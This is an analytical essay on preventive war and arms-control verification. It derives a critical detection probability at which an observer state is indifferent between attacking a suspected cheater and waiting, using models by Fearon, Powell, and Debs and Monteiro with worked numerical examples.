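# Detection probability in arms control and the choice between attacking first and waiting

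## Why a state might attack because it cannot check compliance

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or keep. No world government enforces these agreements, so each party has to judge for itself whether the others are complying. If a state cannot tell, and fears that another is hiding a weapons programme, it may prefer to fight before the weapon is ready.

Suppose two states have agreed not to build a weapon so powerful that its owner could dictate terms to the other. State A, the observer, has kept the agreement and wants to know whether state B has too. B keeps its laboratories closed to foreigners, and from outside, a compliant B looks much like a B that is secretly six months from a finished weapon. A can attack B's facilities now, while the two sides are evenly matched, or it can wait. Waiting here means keeping to the agreement, watching B, and responding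 only if A finds a violation.

B's refusal to open its laboratories proves little, because B might refuse even if it were complying. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI far more capable than people, uses an explanation from the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also expose things a state's security depends on. An ideal inspection would reveal only whether B complies, but real inspectors tend to learn more.

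### Why there is usually a deal better than war

It is not obvious that attacking could ever be A's better choice. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that because wars are costly, two states that could foresee the result of a war would both gain by agreeing to that result without fighting. In Fearon's model, the outcome of a war is uncertain, and both states bear costs whoever wins.

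Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both do at least as well under any peaceful split from 40–60 to 60–40. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' war costs.

A stronger state can demand more, but there are still settlements that both sides prefer to war. If A's chance of winning were 70 per cent, war would be worth 60 to A and 20 to B, and both would prefer any split giving A between 60 and 80.

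The result assumes that there is a true probability that each side would win, that neither government enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided. Fearon thought indivisible prizes were rarely a serious obstacle, since states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. He found two main ways rational governments could still end up at war.

The first is private information combined with a reason to bluff. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight.

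The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal exists that both sides prefer to war, but both know in advance that one of them will have reason to break it later. A state that cannot see into its rival's laboratories also has an information problem, but the missing information is dangerous because of the commitment problem.

### The promise a rising state cannot keep

Now suppose that a new weapon will raise B's chance of winning a war from 50 per cent today to 90 per cent by next year. The prize pays 100 every year. A war fought today would permanently decide who receives it, but the fighting would destroy a fifth of it for good. At even odds, war today is therefore worth half of 80, or 40 a year, to each side, as before.

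Once B has the weapon, war would bring it 72 a year (90 per cent of 80), so it will accept no less than 72 in peace. That leaves A with at most 28 a year, compared with the 40 it can expect by fighting now. To avoid the war, B can offer A the whole 100 this year. This is 60 more than A would get from war, but every year afterwards A gets 12 less than war would have brought, so the gain is gone after five years. A does better to fight if it values a payoff next year at more than about 83 per cent of the same payoff this year.

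B could promise to keep splitting the prize 50–50 after it arms. If A could rely on that promise, both sides would be better off than in war. A cannot rely on it, because once B could win 72 by fighting, it would have no reason to keep accepting 50.

The arithmetic follows Powell's model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which also gives the size of the power shift that makes attack worthwhile. A very patient A does better by attacking when the rise in B's value for war is larger than what peace saves. In the example, peace saves 20 a year and each percentage point on B's chance of winning adds 0.8 to its value for war, so the break-even shift is 25 points. A weapon that took B from 50 to 70 per cent would leave A with 44 a year in peace, so A should accept the weapon even if B were certain to build it. The example's 40-point rise need not lead to war if it is spread over ten years,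 because B could compensate A each year while B was still only slightly stronger.

Fearon's own version is harsher. Retold with the same two roles, A prefers to attack when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are B's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is A's cost of war (counting one year's prize as 1), and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight A gives to next year relative to this one. With p₁ at 50 per cent, c at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, the condition holds once p₂ passes about 56 per cent. In Powell's model the corresponding figure is about 83. Most of the gap comes from a difference in who sets the terms after the shift. Powell lets A set them, so A keeps whatever peace saves. Fearon lets B set them, and B leaves A no better off than another war would. Any exact figure for when attack pays therefore has an assumption about diplomacy built into it, and a contestable one.

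In both models, A can have reason to attack even if it does not fear invasion, because a stronger B will be able to impose a peace that A dislikes. Fearon reads part of the crisis of 1914 this way. German leaders feared that growing Russian military power would let Russia press harder in the Balkans against Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, even if Russia never attacked. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but apart from what Fearon calls the serious difficulties of monitoring such a promise, nobody could have enforced it once Russia was stronger. Fearon claims that this reasoning made German leaders much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

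Powell adds another motive, the expense of staying ready. A government that expects to pay for deterrence indefinitely may come to think a single war would cost less. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that deterring a Soviet Union with a large nuclear force would require the United States to be able, at any instant, to inflict the greater loss. He appears to have weighed a preventive war as the alternative. The United States chose to wait and kept paying for deterrence.

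### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Scholars of war call this a preventive attack, because A strikes now to stop B from becoming stronger later. An attack is pre-emptive when A strikes because it fears that B is about to attack and that whoever strikes first will have the advantage.

Fearon compares pre-emption to a standoff between two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that either state has a 65 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 35 per cent chance if it is struck first, and that each again loses 10 by fighting. Each side then needs at least 55 out of 100 to choose peace over a surprise attack, and no split gives both of them 55. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, and thinks preventive motives have been more common and important in history. He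 quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Powell shows that the two cases share a mechanism, since a state that declines to strike first gives its rival the chance to do so, which is itself a sudden shift in power. The distinction still matters for monitoring, because warning of an imminent attack depends on watching forces that are ready to move. Checking an arms agreement means watching a programme that may be months or years from producing anything, so A has that long to think about what it sees.

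Writers on AI use the words more loosely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work), seems to use "pre-emption" to mean reaching that goal first, without a military strike. Others call a strike on a rival's AI programme pre-emptive even if it comes years before the programme could threaten anyone. Burdette and Demelash keep to the older usage in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. From here on, "preventive attack" covers any attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, including those that AI writers call pre-emptive.

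### Verification, timely detection and breakout

In Fearon's model of preventive war, both states have full information. State A attacks because state B cannot credibly promise how it will behave once it is strong, so better monitoring would not prevent the attack.

Under an arms agreement, B promises not to become strong, rather than to be generous once it is strong. Fearon noted that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack on it. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a commitment problem ever arises if states sometimes abandon armament programmes to avoid preventive wars.

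Part of the answer must lie in what A can observe. When B breaks a promise not to arm, it takes some time to become stronger, and during that time A can still respond from an even position by attacking, building the weapon too or gathering allies. But A can respond in these ways only if it knows that B has started arming.

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, has the longest experience of it. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* gives verification two purposes: to assure other states that a government is complying, and to deter that government from cheating through the risk of early detection. It also says that absolute assurance is impossible, and the agency's experience supports this. Nuclear material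 and activities were found at undeclared places in some states whose declared plants the agency was already inspecting. In the 1990s, it had to extend its methods from checking whether a declaration was correct to also checking whether it was complete.

The detection probability, d, is the chance that if B commits a violation, A will discover it early enough to respond usefully. It measures how good the monitoring is, not how likely B is to cheat, so d can be 90 per cent even if B never cheats.

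How early inspectors must detect a diversion depends on the material. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else prepared could turn plutonium metal into the metal parts of a bomb in 7 to 10 days, while low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, would take 3 to 12 months. Discovering a diversion after one month would therefore be too late if the material were plutonium metal, but not if it were low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's working assumption that a state diverting material plans each step to keep the risk of discovery low until it has at least one device. A detection probability calculated for a state that makes no effort to hide would therefore be too high.

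The response window is the time between the start of a violation and the moment when a response no longer helps. A breakout is a violation that succeeds before the other side can answer it, so if B cheats, the probability of a breakout is 1 − d. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, describes the violator's gamble the same way. A country that cheats gets the larger reward of a breakout if it escapes detection, but only what it would have gotten in an open race if it is caught within the window.

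If the cost of war, the size of the power shift and the likelihood that B will cheat are fixed, a higher detection probability makes waiting more valuable to A, because A can respond usefully to more of B's possible violations and fewer end in a breakout. The value of attacking today does not change. If attacking is better than waiting when A has no monitoring, and worse when monitoring is perfect, A's choice must change at some detection probability in between, called the critical detection probability, d*. Its formula depends on how likely B is to cheat, which a model can take as given or, as the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro do, let B choose.

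Such a point may not exist. If the weapon raised B only from 50 to 70 per cent, the patient state A from the earlier example should wait even if it could detect nothing.

Where d* exists, it is the detection probability at which attacking and waiting have the same expected value for A, meaning the same average outcome when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. This comparison is not a recommendation to attack. It leaves out deaths in third countries, the breach of international law and the chance of bombing the wrong building unless someone has included them in the cost of war. If A attacks because d is below d*, it does so without knowing whether B has cheated, so B may have kept the agreement.

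## The observer's choice when the risk of cheating is given

Suppose A has a fixed estimate, q, of the probability that B will cheat. If q is 0.3, A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B will secretly build the weapon. B's decision actually depends partly on its chance of being caught, but the threshold is easier to understand if we treat B's behaviour as fixed.

A's choice then depends on four values:

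- W is what A gets by attacking now.
- C is what A gets by waiting if B complies.
- R is what A gets by waiting if B cheats and A finds out in time to respond.
- L is what A gets by waiting if B cheats and A does not find out in time.

### Deriving the critical value

If B cheats, waiting gives A R with probability d and L with probability 1 − d. B cheats with probability q and complies with probability 1 − q, so waiting is worth

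(1 − q)C + q[dR + (1 − d)L]

Without any monitoring, d is 0 and waiting is worth (1 − q)C + qL. If that is less than W, detection has to make up the shortfall. Going from no detection to certain detection adds q(R − L), because detection matters only if B cheats, and in that case it replaces L with R. The critical detection probability is the shortfall divided by this gain:

d* = [W − (1 − q)C − qL] / [q(R − L)]

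Suppose W = 40, C = 60, R = 40 and L = 0. Here the weapon would let B dictate terms, so an undetected violation leaves A with nothing. If A discovers the violation in time, it is as well off as if it had attacked at the start.

If A thinks B is as likely to cheat as not (q = 0.5), waiting without monitoring is worth 30, which is 10 less than attacking. Certain detection would add 20 to the value of waiting, so d*, the detection probability at which waiting matches attacking, is 10/20, or 0.5. At q = 0.8, waiting without monitoring is worth 28 less than attacking and certain detection would add 32, so d* is 0.875. If q is one third or less, waiting is worth at least 40, the value of attacking, even without monitoring.

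Now suppose that discovery helps A less, because B has moved its equipment underground by the time A has proof. R is then 20, and the other values are unchanged. At q = 0.6, waiting with perfect detection is worth 24 + 12 = 36, so A does better to attack even if it is certain to catch B, as it does at any q above one half.

| Chance that B cheats (q) | d* if R = 40 | d* if R = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none: waiting is always better | none: waiting is always better |
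| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | none: attack is always better |
| 0.8 | 0.875 | none: attack is always better |

### When there is no critical value

As long as C is the best of the four values and L the worst, d* lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if

(C − W)/(C − L) < q < (C − W)/(C − R)

If the risk of cheating is below the lower limit, A trusts B enough to wait without any monitoring. If it is above the upper limit, A attacks however good the monitoring is. The upper limit matters only if R is less than W. In the example, the lower limit is one third, and the upper limit is one half when R is 20.

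The stakes can also rule out a critical value. If L is at least as large as W, A can accept the weapon, like the patient state facing the smaller power shift in the earlier example. If W is larger than both C and R, A would attack even if it knew B was honest, so their dispute is not about verification. If R is no larger than L, A can do nothing useful with what it learns, so monitoring has no value for this decision.

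### Published versions of the rule

The formula is simplified for exposition, and no published work seems to state it in one line, though its parts are older. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, compared the Soviet Union's choice between launching an all-out nuclear attack and waiting. He defined a "critical risk", the probability of an American first strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between the two. In the notation used here, this is (C − W)/(C − L), the lower limit on q. Ellsberg's probability is the chance that the rival strikes, whereas q is the chance that it secretly arms, and he has no term for detection.

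The closest match is in the online appendix to *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), a paper on wars fought to prevent power shifts. The appendix gives the condition under which a state is indifferent between attacking and making a peaceful offer after its intelligence has detected nothing. Solved for the detection probability, this condition is the formula above with R equal to W, because in their model A responds to a discovery by attacking. Their q is determined by B's own decision. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, addresses the related question of when an agreement with imperfect verification is worth having.

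Debs and Monteiro's version also gives another way to read d*. If monitoring never raises a false alarm, A's suspicion falls from q to q(1 − d)/(1 − qd) when monitoring detects nothing. For example, if q is 0.8 and monitoring would catch 87.5 per cent of violations, A's suspicion falls to one third, the level at which A would wait without monitoring. It also falls to one third if q and d are both 0.5. So when R equals W, monitoring is good enough if detecting nothing would lower A's suspicion to that level.

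### What an attack is worth

The formula treats W as a single known number. This is a lot to assume about a war.

Take a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a formula for how large the prize must be before a first strike pays:

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

where π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can be used, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of mounting the strike. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, the prize must be worth about 122 if the strike works nine times in ten, and 1,020 if it works half the time. The formula assumes that waiting is safe, so it describes a stable nuclear standoff better than a race for a decisive weapon.

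W can include the same risk. Suppose the attack is worth 40 if B does not retaliate and −1,000 if it does. A 5 per cent chance of retaliation makes W equal to −12, which is worse than the 0 that A gets from an undetected violation, so waiting is better whatever q and d are. The break-even chance of retaliation is just under 4 per cent, so A would need to be more than 96 per cent sure that B would not retaliate before attacking could be better than waiting.

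B can therefore make waiting more attractive to A by making its retaliatory forces hard to destroy, even if it admits no inspectors. Ellsberg recommended that the United States do the same by relying on missile submarines, bombers kept in the air, and hardened or mobile missiles rather than weapons that a surprise attack could wipe out. He warned against putting unprotected missiles in Europe because they would probably not survive a Soviet strike but would make an American first strike more effective, giving Soviet leaders more reason to fear one.

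An attack may also succeed but only delay the weapon, because B can rebuild. Debs and Monteiro model this by assuming that a preventive war stops the programme for only N periods. For a very patient A, attacking can be worthwhile only if A's loss per period from B's weapon would exceed its loss from the war divided by N + 1. Suppose that A would lose 60 from a war and 10 a year from the weapon. If the attack delays the programme by three years, the loss from war works out to 15 a year, and A does better to let B arm. If the delay is nine years, the loss is 6 a year, and attacking may be worthwhile.

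In the one-shot example, W is lower if an attack's effect is only temporary, and so is R if A would respond to a discovery with the same attack. If both fall from 40 to 24, d* at q = 0.8 falls from 0.875 to 0.625, and A waits without any monitoring up to q = 0.6. So doubts about whether bombing works are a reason to accept weaker monitoring, even though they also make a discovery less useful.

W also depends on whether B has cheated, because destroying a real weapons programme gains A something that bombing an innocent country does not. A single W taken from the case where A's suspicions are right therefore overstates the value of attacking. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, give the two cases separate values. In their numerical example, peace with no bomb is worth 1 to the attacker, destroying a real bomb 0.7, attacking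 a country without one 0.2, and leaving a real bomb alone 0. Attacking is then better than waiting only if the attacker believes the probability of a bomb is above about 53 per cent. If both attacks were worth 0.7, the threshold would be 30 per cent.

In the corrected main example, W stays at 40 if B has cheated and falls to 20 if B is innocent. At q = 0.5 the average W is 30, and waiting is the better choice at any d. At q = 0.8 the average W is 36 and d* is 0.75.

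A may not be able to know even an average. Crooked Timber's *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004), a blog post written after the invasion of Iraq, argues that the consequences of starting a war are highly unpredictable, while those of waiting a few months are fairly easy to describe. If A waits, the threat will grow or fade, and at worst A has to fight later from a weaker position. In Iraq, the alternative to war was to let the United Nations inspectors under Hans Blix finish their work. The argument is persuasive when a few months change little, as in Iraq, but much weaker when B could complete a decisive weapon in that time.

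Some of the uncertainty comes from third parties. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, studies an agent that has located another and must decide whether to strike without knowing who else is nearby. In one example the other agent is a known aggressor, and striking gives the agent 2.63 expected periods of survival out of three, against 1.91 for doing nothing. Striking is guaranteed to remain better only if the agent thinks the probability that some unseen party will act is at most 44.5 per cent. With two hundred later periods, that threshold falls to 3.9 per cent. These are worst-case results, since they allow for an unseen party that helps those who hold back and attacks those who strike, and they do not show that striking is usually wrong. Unlike the agent in the model, states know which other states exist, but they know much less about which of them would join a war. The model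 therefore gives good reason not to calculate W as if A and B were alone.

### What A can do with a discovery

Monitoring helps only to the extent that R exceeds L, and R depends on what A does next. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a government that learns of a violation in time can restart its own programme or go on waiting. Restarting brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, while waiting leaves the government exactly where it would have been had it discovered nothing. A state that would not act on the evidence should therefore set R equal to L, whatever its inspectors can detect.

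Racing may also be a worse response than it sounds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips that could enforce an agreement's rules, argues that under agreements that rely on verification alone, quick detection keeps the two sides' chances of winning roughly even, because the compliant side can respond rapidly. But both sides would still own large stocks of computing hardware, which they could turn at once to the work that the agreement had banned, and the race could be faster and more dangerous as a result. If so, R is lower than an even chance of winning would suggest, and d* is higher.

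Before it discovers anything, A can also impose sanctions, build up its defences or start arming itself, instead of attacking openly or waiting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, describes hostile measures against a rival's project ranging from espionage through covert sabotage to broader hostilities. Ellsberg allowed for such options by letting "Wait" stand for the best alternative to a strike.

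A third option can change what A does when detection is below the threshold. Suppose A can also leave the agreement and arm openly, which is worth 45 whatever B does. Attacking is worth 40, so it is now never the best choice. With the original numbers and q at 0.5, waiting is better than arming only if d is above 0.75, while it is better than attacking if d is above 0.5. But if monitoring falls short of the higher threshold, the result is an arms race rather than a war. At q = 0.8, waiting is worth only 44 even with perfect detection, so A would arm. Anyone who claims that poor monitoring leads to attack has to show first that attacking is better than these other options.

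### An observer that cannot estimate q

The hardest number in the formula to defend is probably q. The American judge Posner (2004), in *Posner [Chicago]: Preventive War* argued that a government should decide on war by comparing costs and benefits, even if the threat is remote. He admitted that the likelihood and size of a distant threat are difficult to gauge, citing the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but he did not think this a compelling argument against preventive war. His numerical example, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004), simply assumes a 0.5 probability that the adversary will eventually attack, at a cost to the victim of 100. The result depends mostly on that probability, which nobody can check.

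A government with no good estimate can turn the formula round. Given a detection probability, it can ask how likely cheating would have to be for attack to pay:

q = (C − W)/[C − dR − (1 − d)L]

With the original numbers, this threshold is one third if A can detect nothing, one half if d is 0.5, and about 83 per cent if d is 0.9. With monitoring as good as 0.9, A does not need to know whether q is 0.2 or 0.6, because it should wait in either case. It only needs to judge whether cheating is more than 83 per cent likely. Better detection therefore makes the decision less sensitive to q, which is the estimate A is least able to make.

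This does not help a government that assumes the worst. If A acts as though q were 1, then with R equal to W it will wait only if detection is certain, which no inspectorate can guarantee. Such a government will wait under imperfect monitoring only if responding to a proven violation is better than attacking on suspicion, as it might be if proof brought in allies who would otherwise stay out. With R at 50 and the other values unchanged, d* is 0.8 even if A is sure B will cheat.

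Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found that in highly ambiguous situations many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. If A's best estimate of q is 0.3, it might act as if q were 0.4, and so demand a d of 0.25 when it would otherwise have needed no monitoring. But attacking has its own worst outcomes, including a long war against a country that had kept its word. Pessimism about these favours waiting, so pessimism alone does not determine whether A leans towards attacking or waiting.

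### Objections to deciding by expected value

A will face this choice only once, so an acceptable average outcome is little comfort if losing to B would end A as an independent state. The usual reply is to include A's attitude to risk in the values it assigns to outcomes. Ellsberg's 1960 paper does this by using numbers that reflect a government's preferences among gambles as well as among outcomes. If A regards an undetected violation as so terrible that L is −60, d* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when q = 0.5. But A must treat the chance of disaster in a war the same way, which lowers W and pushes d* back down, so fear of catastrophe is not by itself an argument for attacking.

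A second objection is that the leaders who use the formula also choose its inputs. Levy argues in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that the preventive motive arises from leaders' perceptions of decline and their fear of its consequences. Leaders who already want a war can choose a high q and a low C, and the formula will then favor war. Ellsberg conceded that his own framework was "at most" a "machine for asking useful questions", but he also complained that policymakers who dismiss such models as too simple tend to rely on cruder ones without saying so. His complaint applies here, because anyone who claims that a rival must be attacked before it is too late has assumed values for q, R and L. Writing those values down at least lets others argue with them.

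States may lawfully use force only in self-defence or with the authorisation of the United Nations Security Council, and lawyers usually take self-defence to require an imminent threat. A secret programme that may not exist, working on a weapon that may be a year away, does not meet that standard, even if attacking has the higher expected value. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005), Eric Posner and Alan Sykes model the use of force against "rogue" states and argue that under certain conditions it may be proper to widen the self-defence exception. A government that accepts the existing rule can still use the formula, but with W as the value of its best lawful alternative to waiting, such as sanctions or arming in turn.

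## The threshold when the rival decides whether to cheat

So far q, the chance that B cheats, has been a fixed number. But B can predict how A will act on its estimate of q. Suppose A's monitoring catches half of all violations, and A thinks cheating is unlikely enough that it should wait unless it detects a violation. B then has an even chance of getting away with cheating and may well try it, so A's estimate was too low. If A instead assumes that B will certainly arm, and attacks regardless of what its monitoring finds, B has no reason to spend money on a weapon it will never get to use. B then complies, so A has no reason to attack and goes back to waiting, which again gives B a reason to cheat.

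Debs and Monteiro deal with this by treating arming as a choice B makes while anticipating A's response. The critical detection probability in their model has a different formula from the earlier one, and falling below it has different consequences.

### The order of moves

The basic game lasts two periods, which can stand for this year and next year. The two states divide a prize each year.

1. B secretly decides whether to pay k for a weapon that will be ready next year.
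2. A receives a signal. If B is arming, the signal reveals it with probability p_s, which is d in the notation used here. If B is not arming, A sees nothing, so there are no false alarms.
3. A either attacks or offers B a share of this year's prize. B accepts any share at least as good as what it could get by fighting.
4. Next year A makes another offer, which must match whatever B could then get from a war. An attack in the first year always stops the weapon.

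Keep the earlier figures, with a prize of 100 a year and a war today worth 40 to each side. Since A makes the offers, it gives B 40 and keeps 60. Suppose the weapon costs B 9 and would raise B's value for war to 90, and that both states count next year's payoffs at 90 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the formulas are those of Debs and Monteiro. Over the two years the payoffs are:

| | A waits | A attacks |
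|---|---|---|
| B complies | A gets 114, B gets 76 | A gets 94, B gets 76 |
| B arms | A gets 69, B gets 112 | A gets 94, B gets 67 |

Three quantities describe everything in the table. The value that war destroys, c, is 100 − 40 − 40 = 20, and all of it comes out of A's share. The discounted power shift, S, is 0.9 × (90 − 40) = 45, the amount A loses and B gains if the weapon is finished. The cost of arming, k, is 9.

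In two cases, monitoring does not affect whether there is a war. If S is no larger than k, B does not want the weapon even if nobody is watching. If S is larger than k but no larger than c, B arms and A tolerates it, even with proof that the weapon is finished, because A would lose more from a war than from the weapon.

### How much detection deters B

Suppose now that S is larger than both k and c, as it is in the example, and that A attacks only when it catches B. If B arms, it pays k for certain and gains S only if A misses the violation. B therefore complies as long as (1 − d)S is no more than k, which gives

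d* = 1 − k/S

In the example, d* is 1 − 9/45, or 0.8. If monitoring is at least that good, B does not arm, so A is right to wait when it sees nothing.

The cost of war does not appear in this formula. In the earlier formula, where q was fixed, the threshold came from A's decision, and a costlier war lowered it. Here the threshold is the point at which cheating stops being worthwhile for B. A's war cost matters only because it must be below S for B to believe that A would attack.

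B will risk a war to save so little because, in this game, an attack takes nothing from it except the money it spent on the weapon. A never offers B more than B's value for war, so B gets 76 over the two years whether or not A attacks. Real leaders usually have more to lose, including their own positions. If B lost a further 20 when attacked, the threshold would be (45 − 9)/(45 + 20), or about 0.55. The figure of 0.8 therefore depends on B losing almost nothing in a preventive war.

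### What happens below the threshold

If d is 0.5, neither state can settle on one option. If B always complied, A would always wait, so B would do better to arm. But if B always armed, A would always attack, so B would do better to comply. In the only stable outcome, each state chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

Take A first. After it sees nothing, its suspicion falls to q(1 − d)/(1 − qd), as before. Attacking costs A 20 for certain, while waiting costs it 45 if B has in fact armed. A is indifferent when its remaining suspicion multiplied by S equals c, here at 20/45, or 44 per cent. Solving for the probability that B arms gives

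q = c/[cd + (1 − d)S]

For B, let r be the probability that A waits after seeing nothing. Arming pays off only if A misses the violation and then also decides to wait, so B is indifferent when (1 − d)rS = k. That gives

r = k/[(1 − d)S]

With d at 0.5, q is about 0.62 and r is 0.4. In 1,000 such confrontations, B would arm in about 615. A would detect the arming in 308 of these and attack. In the other 692 cases A would detect nothing, but it would still attack in 415. Of those attacks, 185 would be against a B that was arming and 231 against a B that had kept the agreement (the figures are rounded). War would follow in about 72 per cent of all cases, and about 32 per cent of the wars would be against a state that had not armed.

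| Detection probability (d) | B arms | A waits after seeing nothing | War | Wars against a B that had not armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 20% | 80% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 40% | 72% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 67% | 67% | 14% |
| 0.79 | 79% | 95% | 64% | 2% |
| 0.8 or more | 0% | 100% | 0% | none |

Debs and Monteiro prove that better detection lowers both the probability of war and the share of wars that are mistaken. In the table, though, the probability of war falls little before the threshold. Raising the detection probability from zero to 0.79 lowers the probability of war by only 16 percentage points, and the last percentage point of detection needed to reach the threshold removes the remaining 64.

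B also arms more often as monitoring improves toward the threshold. Seeing nothing reassures A more when monitoring is good, so B can cheat more often before A's remaining suspicion reaches 44 per cent. When d is just below 0.8, nearly all wars follow a real discovery. More violations also succeed, because A trusts a clean result more. B ends up with the weapon in about 9 per cent of cases when d is 0 and about 16 per cent when d is 0.79.

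These changes cancel out exactly for A. It expects 94 at every detection probability below 0.8, the same as if it had attacked, and 114 from 0.8 upwards. B expects 76 throughout. Monitoring below the threshold is therefore worth nothing to the state that pays for it, at least by this accounting, though it still benefits anyone else who would suffer from the war.

The risk of war drops suddenly at 0.8 only because the model assumes that A knows exactly what the weapon costs B and what B would gain from it. If A were unsure of k, some versions of B would give up cheating at 0.7 and others only at 0.9, and the risk would fall more gradually.

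### What changes in the simple rule

When B chooses whether to cheat, A still waits above the threshold d*, but does not always attack below it. There, A sometimes attacks and sometimes waits on the same evidence. Game theorists often read such probabilities as each side's uncertainty about the other rather than as deliberate randomizing, so that r = 0.4 means B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A's government will hold back.

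The earlier formula still holds. If q is 0.62, it gives a threshold of 0.5, which is A's actual detection probability in the example. B's cheating settles at the level where the formula favors neither attacking nor waiting. A cannot resolve this by estimating q more carefully from B's past conduct, because q depends on how B expects A to act on the estimate.

Making war moderately more destructive can also make it more frequent, although a large enough increase prevents it. If war destroyed 40 instead of 20, A would need to be much more suspicious before attacking. B would then arm 94 per cent of the time at d = 0.5, A would catch it more often, and the probability of war would rise from 72 to 79 per cent. If war destroyed 45 or more, A would let B arm and there would be no war. I would not expect real governments to follow this pattern closely, since it depends on both sides calculating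 and recalculating each other's odds.

### Why war over a chosen power shift needs uncertainty

In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) object that power shifts "just happen" in older models of preventive war, such as Fearon's and Powell's. If B must choose to build the weapon, and building it takes time, A can threaten to attack before B finishes. If A is certain to see the violation and would rather fight than accept the weapon, B never starts. They conclude that with perfect information peace always prevails, however large the potential shift in power.

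Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* applies this result to the older theory and argues that B's inability to promise restraint once strong cannot cause a war over a fully observable build-up, because the threat of attack prevents the build-up. B's inability to promise not to arm in secret can still cause one. Kocher adds that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from decisions to arm, not from economic growth. West Germany and Japan grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s, but neither built a correspondingly powerful military, and Washington never treated their growth as a security threat.

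The conclusion depends on A's threat being believable. Kocher applies the argument to China, suggesting that the United States could deter it from building a navy of global reach because the work would be visible and take decades. But China has nuclear weapons, and if a war with China would harm the United States more than the new navy would, the model predicts that China builds the navy in full view and the United States accepts it. The two countries remain at peace in that case, even though the visibility of the work does not deter China.

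Debs and Monteiro call a war "mistaken" when A attacks a B that has not armed. They reject the word "accidental", which the political scientist Spaniel used in a reply to their work on the blog Duck of Minerva. A chooses the war deliberately, and the choice is reasonable given what A knows. Bas and Coe find that such wars can also arise in a different game, in which a weapons programme advances by chance over several years and the observer waits until the weapon seems imminent.

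Both states must also agree on the value of d. If A's government loses confidence in its intelligence services, as Debs and Monteiro think happened in Washington between the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, its estimate of d can fail to meet its threshold even though B has changed nothing. In the example, a fall in d from 0.85 to 0.75 raises the probability of war from zero to 66 per cent if B knows about the loss of confidence and adjusts to it.

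### Changing the cost and the reward of cheating

Since d* is 1 − k/S, A can also reach safety by lowering the threshold. Spaniel argues that inspections do this by raising k. They keep B from using the easiest and cheapest places to build a weapon, so if B still wants to arm, it must do so somewhere slower and more expensive. If inspections doubled the cost of the weapon to 18, d* would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, even if the inspectors never found anything.

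S depends partly on the agreement's limits. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), Fearon asks how low these limits can safely go when states choose how much to arm as well as whether to fight. Lower limits save both sides money, but they also raise the reward for breakout, because a given number of secret weapons matters more when the other side has few.

Suppose each state's chance of victory equals its share of all the weapons, and B can secretly build 20 more at a cost of 9. If the agreement allows 100 each, the extra weapons raise B's chance from 50 to about 55 per cent. That gain is worth only about 4 to B after discounting, so B does not cheat and A needs no monitoring. If the limit is 10 each, B's chance rises to 75 per cent, S is 22.5 and d* is 0.6. If the agreement bans all weapons, the 20 secret ones make B certain to win, S is 45 and d* is 0.8.

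Deep cuts therefore need better monitoring than shallow ones, but they may also make monitoring easier. Finding one weapon proves a violation of a complete ban, whereas under a limit of 100 an inspector who finds a weapon still has to count the others. A lower limit makes A safer only if d rises faster than d* as the limit falls.

### When the states face each other year after year

Two years is a short time for a rivalry. In the longer version of the game that Debs and Monteiro analyse, B can try to arm in any year, and a weapon, once finished, keeps its value for good. B still pays for it only once. The threshold becomes

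d* = 1 − (1 − δ)k/S

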